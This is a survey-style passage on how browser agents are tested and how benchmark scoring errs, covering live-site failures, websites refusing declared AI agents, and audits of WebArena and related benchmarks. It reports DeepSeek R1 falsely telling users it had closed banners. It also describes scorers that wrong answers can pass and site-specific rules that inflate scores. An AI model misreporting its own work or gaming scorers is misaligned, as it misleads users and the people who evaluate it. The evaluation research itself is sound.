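Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs from OpenClaw. Bot defences stopped the agent in eight of them. In seven, the agent stopped just before the final step, and in five it got stuck at a login or sign-up page. The rest included wrong products, invented details and endless loops. If this sample is typical, bot defences caused about 31 of the model's 102 failures, and the model completed about 42% of the tasks where bot defences did not stop it.

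GLM-5 encountered such a defence when it had to apply for a flat on Zillow. The site asked it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. The agent held the button for three seconds, then tried to open the listings directly by their URLs, and then tried to simulate a touch. When none of this worked, it moved to a different rental site, but did not submit an application there either. The agent had recognised the obstacle correctly but could not get past it, while a person would have done so in seconds.

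Zhang and colleagues call the failures near the end of a task "last-mile hesitation", in which an agent does everything right but doesn't commit. Their main example is a purchase from Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop. Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the cart, opened the checkout and began to type the delivery address. The recording ends in the middle of the street name, less than three minutes into a 30-minute limit.

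The blocking software, a safety mechanism, seems to have ended the run and caused this failure, so the agent was probably not hesitating. While the agent was typing, the checkout page automatically sent the shop a draft of the order with an empty address, and the software wrongly identified the draft as the final request. According to TIGER-AI-Lab, the software shuts down the agent as soon as it catches a matching request. The published descriptions of the other six cases are too short to show whether the same thing happened.

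This artifact comes from testing on a live site. Unlike the designers of a demo shop, who know every request that their checkout sends, designers of a live benchmark have to work out the requests from the outside, and the site's owner can change them at any time.

### BrowserArena: tasks and votes from users

In most benchmarks, researchers choose the tasks and define success. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) left both to users. The study recruited people through Prolific, a service for paid research participants, and kept 109 tasks from 98 of them. Two models, picked at random from five, attempted each task on the open web with Browser Use. The participant then viewed both results, with an animation of each agent's steps, and voted for one or for a tie.

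This method works for vague requests that have no single correct answer, but it doesn't measure how often agents succeed, because a run can win the vote even when both runs failed.

DeepSeek R1 came first, even though it was the only one of the five models that could not process screenshots. But five models make ten pairs, and each pair was compared only about 11 times, which is too few to establish a ranking or to conclude that screenshots don't help.

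The participants' comments on individual steps are more useful than the ranking. Anupam and colleagues grouped these comments and found three recurring problems: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and direct navigation to web addresses. They built a separate set of tasks for each problem so that it would occur often enough to study. On the banner tasks, R1 consistently gave users false reports of closing the banners, although it could not detect them.

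People using agents on the open web revealed problems that the researchers had not specified in advance, and the researchers then studied those problems with tasks designed to trigger them. This is a good way to combine the two kinds of test.

Anupam and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the human voters. On 25 of the tasks, GPT-4o chose the same option as the original participant 68% of the time, and o4-mini 58% of the time. When new participants were shown the same runs, their majority choice matched the original vote 63% of the time, so GPT-4o did about as well as other people. The researchers nonetheless describe the models' results as a sizeable gap between models and people.

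Most of the disagreement among people was about when to call a tie. When the researchers removed ties, the new participants' majority vote matched the original vote every time. GPT-4o's 68% agreement includes ties, so it isn't comparable with that result. With only 25 tasks, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

### What people ask browser agents to do

BrowserArena's tasks come from users, but they don't show what people ask of browser agents in daily life, because Anupam and colleagues told participants to avoid questions that a search page or a chatbot could answer. Zhang and colleagues asked people which websites they use regularly, but kept only tasks that involve submitting something. Both rules make the tests more demanding but remove simple lookups, which may be among the most common requests.

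An agent's overall score can depend more on the mix of tasks than on its skill at any of them. An agent that completes 90% of lookups and 30% of purchases will complete 78% of all requests if 80% are lookups and the rest are purchases, but 42% if those shares are reversed. The records of a widely used browser agent could supply the real shares. Without them, a live benchmark's overall score, like a demo suite's, is an average over the tasks its designers chose.

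### Websites that refuse declared agents

A website can also treat an agent differently from a person. Every browser identifies itself with a short text called a User-Agent string, and some AI companies' agents use this string to declare their names. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how sites respond to these names. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 16 identities. The requests were otherwise the same, so any consistent difference had to come from the declared name.

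Web pages also change by themselves between visits, so the researchers requested each page three times as an ordinary Chrome browser. They counted a page as altered only if it differed from these copies by more than they normally differ from each other. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded.

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
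| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |

About one site in five refused an agent that called itself ChatGPT-User. Nearly all the refusals of AI identities recurred four or five days later. Sites can list the bots they don't want in a public file called robots.txt, but 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose file did not exclude them. Three quarters of all refusals came from sites that use Cloudflare or Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect web pages for many owners.

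The sites mostly seem to be rejecting visitors that fake their identity. They blocked a fake Googlebot as often as a fake ChatGPT-User, although few sites want to keep out Google's real crawler. Chen and colleagues also used Anthropic's real Claude fetcher, which works from addresses that the company publishes, to try to open 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. It retrieved 77% of the pages. The fetcher itself declined to open another 14%, and sites blocked it from only 2%.

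The share of sites an agent can't read is therefore probably closer to 4% than to 20% if the agent can prove its identity. The higher figure applies to agents that don't run from a company's published addresses, which includes most research and open-source agents. These agents could avoid many of the refusals by claiming to be Chrome, so they currently lose access to some sites by identifying themselves accurately.

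Some sites still refuse an agent that hides its name. On a smaller set of 1,028 sites, Chen and colleagues compared each set-up with a full Chrome browser on a university network. Chrome running without a visible window, as it does for many automated agents, was refused by 12.9% of the sites even when it identified itself as ordinary Chrome. Two teams that test the same agent on the same live tasks could therefore get different scores if only one of them runs the browser without a window.

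### How refusals affect an agent's answers

Chen and colleagues then tested whether refusals change what an agent tells its user. Six open models summarised 38 pages that had refused requests identified as coming from an AI, and answered a question about what each site offered. Each model worked once from the page a browser received and once from what the agent received. Another model then judged whether the two versions would give a user different information. Two ordinary copies of the same page did so in up to 25% of cases. Refusals raised the rate by 83 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model.

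The large effect is unsurprising, because a page that only announces a block has nothing to summarise. An agent that reported the block would presumably also count as giving different information, so the result shows that refusals deprive users of information, but not that agents hide the refusals from them.

Altered pages may be more troubling, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. The unknown research bot also received most of the alterations, so most were not aimed at AI agents in particular, but they still changed what the models told users. When a site sent a shortened page, the models' answers differed in content 61 to 78 percentage points more often than they did between two ordinary copies. When it sent a different page, the increase was 31 to 60 points. One major news publisher sent AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which neither browsers nor the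 imitation Googlebot received. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that included text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy.

Demo sites are made for testing agents, so they don't turn agents away unless their designers build in refusals. These would be easy to add. For example, WAREX's proxy can already replace a page with an error message, and could return a refusal in the same way.

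Refusals are also one of the few disturbances whose frequency has been measured, so researchers can estimate how much they lower an agent's success rate. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks when no site refuses it, its success rate would fall by about 13 percentage points if 21% of popular sites refused it, and by about 2 if 4% did. This assumes that a refusal always makes the task fail and that the tasks are spread evenly over those sites.

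### Expired tasks and unexplained failures

Tasks on live websites stop working as the sites change. Of 650 Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues checked after about two years, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If all of these had become impossible at a steady rate, about 15% of a new set of tasks would become impossible within six months. An agent that could complete 60% of the tasks at the start would then score about 51%, without having become any worse. This estimate is pessimistic because a task with an outdated solution may still be possible by another route.

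Xue and colleagues plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will then come from partly different tasks.

Designers of live benchmarks also tend to exclude the websites that cause the most trouble. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection, and WebVoyager left out those that require a login or a CAPTCHA. This is sensible, because a test can't measure how well an agent uses a site it can't enter. But it makes the remaining sites more like WebArena's copies, which have no bot defences. ClawBench kept many protected sites, so its scores depend both on whether agents can get into websites and on how well they use them.

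Live tests are also expensive to repeat. Running Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw cost $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for one run of all 153 tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that such costs limited how many repeated trials and variations they could report.

The hardest problem is finding out why an agent failed. If it fails to book a hotel room on a live site, the cause could be the model, the harness, a bot check, a redesigned page or a hotel that sold out that morning. ClawBench's recordings made it possible to spot the interrupted Soko Glam purchase. But a recording shows only what happened in that run, and nobody can repeat that run with just one thing changed.

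Part of Chen and colleagues' design could make such failures easier to explain. They made ordinary browser visits to the same page before and after each set of agent visits, usually within a minute or two. A live benchmark could likewise have a person or a simple script check that each task is possible just before and after the agent attempts it. If both checks succeed but the agent fails, an expired task or a site outage is unlikely to be the cause. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the researcher would still have to run the same model in at least two harnesses at about the same time.

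## Audits of how benchmarks score agents

Even when a run goes smoothly and the recording is complete, the score can be wrong. Suppose again that an agent is looking for the HP fax machine in WebArena's shop, and that the reference answer for its price is "$279.49". Several things can go wrong with the scoring:

- The task is broken. If the shop no longer lists the machine, no agent can find the price, yet every agent fails.
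- The scorer rejects a valid answer, such as "279.49 dollars", because it doesn't match the reference exactly.
- The scorer accepts a wrong answer. If it only looks for "$279.49" somewhere in the reply, an agent can pass by listing every price on the page.
- Evidence is missing. If the task is to put the machine in the cart and the log contains only the agent's clicks, nobody can check what ended up in the cart.
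- The agent succeeds without the intended skill, for example because its developers put the address of the product page in its instructions.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, group such faults by which of two conditions they violate. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes all runs that complete the task and no others.

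### Failures that should have been passes

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. A different team from WebRetriever's did this audit. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
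|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 15.3% |

On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the scorer marked its answer wrong. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

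The overall rate has a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. WebArena's could be from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's could be as high as 14%. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers judged, the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 8% to 20%. Those runs were harder to judge than average because they included every disagreement between the models.

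When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the evidence, one of the two models detected 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, so the same scorer would produce a higher figure in an audit of stronger agents. Suppose a scorer marks one in ten successes as failures. An agent that completes 20 of 100 tasks gets 82 recorded failures, of which 2 are wrong (2%). An agent that completes 80 gets 28 recorded failures, of which 8 are wrong (29%).

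*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's recorded failures on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. In each of four set-ups, the original scorer passed 43 to 51 tasks, and human reviewers found another 9 to 14 successes among the tasks it had marked as failed. The scorer had missed 16% to 25% of the confirmed successes.

Neither audit could find false successes, because the reviewers looked only at failures. A corrected score from such an audit can only go up.

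### Passes that should have been failures

Zhu and colleagues audited benchmarks using a list of questions they call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They estimate that WebArena's answer matching and language-model judge overstate success by 1.4% to 5.2%.

In one WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted it. The substring check also ignores extra text, so an agent can pass some tasks by listing many possible answers.

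WebArena's judge accepts an empty reply on tasks with the reference answer "N/A", so an agent that does nothing scores 4.4%. In experiments on difficult settings, a fault that made an agent give up on every task would therefore lower its score to about 4% rather than zero.

The checklist leaves room for judgement. The paper's main text criticises WebArena for not validating its judge, but the paper's detailed assessment gives WebArena credit for measuring the judge's accuracy.

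Changes that accumulate on self-hosted sites can also produce false successes. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of how to present pages to agents, found six such successes. Counting them as failures reversed one of its conclusions.

Auditors can find lenient checks without waiting for an agent to benefit from them. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model read the code of official scorers and wrote wrong answers that might pass. Of the 158 findings that survived checking, 91 were flaws that made the scorer too lenient and 29 were flaws that made it too strict. One scorer for a data-processing task gave full marks even if every transaction went to an "unknown customer". These counts don't measure how often agents submit such answers, and the examples are not web tasks. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that most scoring errors reject successful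 attempts.

### What WebArena-Verified repaired

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* keeps WebArena's sites but revises its tasks and scoring. Reviewers checked all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected reference answers. The new scorer does not use substring matching or a language-model judge.

Agents now have to return their answer in a fixed structure with separate fields for the task type, the outcome and any data. The scorer converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month in a task about monthly orders. An agent can also report that it found nothing or lacked permission, whereas the original benchmark used "N/A" for every impossible task.

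For tasks that involve navigation or changes to a site, the new scorer examines a log of the messages between the browser and the site. This can make scoring stricter. In one example from ServiceNow, an agent opens the right page but never retrieves the data the user asked for. The original scorer passes this run because it checks only the page, but the new scorer fails it.

The paper *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives (successes scored as failures) on the one baseline agent it evaluated. This doesn't establish how much other agents' scores would change, or in which direction, because scores rise when a benchmark accepts more valid answers and fall when it catches more incomplete runs.

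The saved answers and logs may be the most useful improvement, because researchers can rescore old runs after someone finds a fault. Each result also records the version of the tasks and the scorer. This matters because the paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while the project's documentation describes one of 258, so two scores on "WebArena-Verified Hard" may not be comparable.

### Emergence WebVoyager: agreeing on what counts as success

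People may disagree about what a task on a live website requires. Emergence WebVoyager (Akkil and colleagues, March 2026) lists 11 shortcomings in WebVoyager's tasks and in how researchers had used them, including expired dates, differences between countries and many ambiguous instructions. One task is to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although its author probably only wanted the agent to find one. If a task is to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, one annotator may pass an agent that runs the search, while another expects it to name a preprint.

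Teams had also changed the test in different ways. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Browser Use's developers also had people recheck runs that the automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had marked as successful, so the rechecking, like the audits of failures, could only raise the score.

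The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each one names the website the agent must use, and a program sets dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent on a site the task requires. The agent may try again after an outage or similar outside problem, but not after its own mistake. Two researchers judge every run against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

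Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Scoring alone can't be assumed to explain this 18-point drop, because the tasks changed too. About 10% of the revised tasks need deeper reasoning, more steps or changing information. Even if Operator had failed all of these, they would account for only about half of the drop. The rest could come from stricter scoring, the requirement to stay on one site, the removal of easy tasks, or changes to the websites and to Operator itself. Scoring the same recorded runs under both sets of rules would have isolated the effect of scoring.

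### STeP: a high score from site-specific rules

A benchmark score can mislead about an agent's general ability even when every run is judged correctly. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) with STeP, which then led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%. Its score was more than double the best in the original WebArena paper and over 10 points ahead of the next agent.

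STeP's developers wrote policies, or fixed procedures, for the kinds of task in WebArena. For example, one policy opened a forum user's profile by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works on WebArena's forum, but it would fail on a site whose profile addresses follow a different pattern, or on the same forum if its owner changed the pattern.

STeP's developers aimed to combine policies for tasks known in advance, so Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. A company that wants an agent for one stable website might choose the same design. But WebArena had no unseen sites or tasks, so its leaderboard couldn't show how much of the score would carry over to other websites. Kapoor and colleagues expected the score to fall drastically on new sites, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

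Audits also found that STeP's developers had marked some incorrect runs as correct and left out eight tasks. WebArena's forum limits how often a user can post, so an agent is more likely to fail if it attempts several posting tasks in a row.

Site-specific help continued after STeP. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent with short prompts for different categories of WebArena task, loosely inspired by OpenAI's prompts for individual sites. The paper also used its own scoring set-up, in which five copies of GPT-4.1 voted on some answers, so the agent's score can't be compared directly with one from WebArena's original scorer.

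*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tests agents on 165 tasks, about a quarter of those on four WebArena-Verified sites, after the agents have adapted to the rest. This can reveal whether an agent has only learned particular tasks. It wouldn't expose STeP's rule for profile addresses, because the held-out tasks use the same sites.

Changing the sites tests that better. *TimeWarp* uses several historical versions of each site, and WebArena-Pro includes different applications that do the same job. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning* trains agents on copies of real websites and tests them on sites they haven't seen. The WebArena team's later project, WebArena-Infinity, evaluates agents in "evolving environments". Even these tests lose some value once they are public, because developers can write rules for the new sites too.

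### How scoring errors distort a comparison

Scoring errors matter less in a comparison if they affect both settings equally. Let *P* be the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that the scorer wrongly fails, and *b* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Then

measured success = *P*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *P*)*b*

The table shows what happens when the scorer wrongly fails 10% of successes and never passes a failure.

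| True success, demo and real site | Where the scorer makes errors | Measured success | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | Both sites | 72% and 54% | 20 points | 18 points |
| 80% and 60% | Demo site only | 72% and 60% | 20 points | 12 points |
| 60% and 60% | Real site only | 60% and 54% | 0 | 6 points |

When *a* and *b* are the same in both settings, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, so the errors shrink a gap but don't create one. When the error rates differ between settings, they can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

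Adding runs doesn't correct the false 6-point gap in the last row. A study with about 1,070 runs in each setting would detect the gap four times out of five, and a larger study would make it look more convincing.

The same scorer can have different error rates in the two settings. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares an ordinary browser agent with Baya, an agent that can act through a site's programming interface. For some tasks, WebArena-Verified's scorer checks for a particular request from the browser. Baya can create the right forum post without sending that request, so the scorer would mark a completed task as failed. The researchers therefore scored such tasks by the agent's answer or the final state of the site.

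In a subtler example from Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25, using one version of their harness, so extra steps seemed to do harm. Human review raised the totals to 58 and 57, because the scorer had missed 9 successes at the lower limit and 14 at the higher one. The original six-task gap could have been chance, but the review reduced it to one. An agent with steps to spare may reach the right result and then carry on, so a scorer that checks only the end of the run can miss the success.

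Researchers can estimate these errors by having people review a random sample of both passes and failures from each setting. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which setting a run came from. With estimates of *a* and *b* for each setting, the formula gives a corrected success rate:

*P* = (measured success − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the last row of the table, this correction changes the real site's 54% back to 60%. Its accuracy depends on the estimates, so a small review sample adds uncertainty to the comparison.

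### Scoring on demo sites, copies and live sites

Demo sites make scoring easiest because their builders can log every change. WebPageBench's scorer, for example, reads the recorded purchase instead of interpreting the final page. But even with a complete log, a score can be wrong if the expected answer is wrong. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tests agents in fully controlled synthetic environments, a manual check of 20 environments found one with a wrong expected value. Five others had an unclear output format, such as required spacing that wasn't in the instructions.

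Testers can also inspect the database of a self-hosted copy, but real software has more places where a change can occur and more ways to complete a task. A scorer that checks only the expected place may reject a valid alternative or miss an unwanted change elsewhere. Simple question-answering tasks are easier to score. On *TimeWarp*'s copies, fixed rules cover 229 of 231 goals and agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs checked, although both methods could make the same mistake.

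On live sites, testers usually have no access to the database, and correct answers change. Akkil and colleagues cite disagreement of 20% to 40% between automatic judges and people on WebVoyager. Human review is also imperfect, since BrowserArena's voters often disagreed about ties.

Even a desktop benchmark can have these problems if it uses live pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and they report that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop 13 broken tasks could cause, and it would mean that the agent could otherwise have passed all of them.

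Differences in scoring are especially likely to distort a comparison between a demo site and a live one, because the demo's scorer can read a log that the live site doesn't provide. If a program scores the demo runs and a language model judges the live runs from screenshots, part of the gap in results may come from the scoring. Researchers can check this by having the screenshot judge score the demo runs too. Its disagreements with the log-based scores directly measure its errors on the demo site, though it may make more errors on the live site's busier pages.
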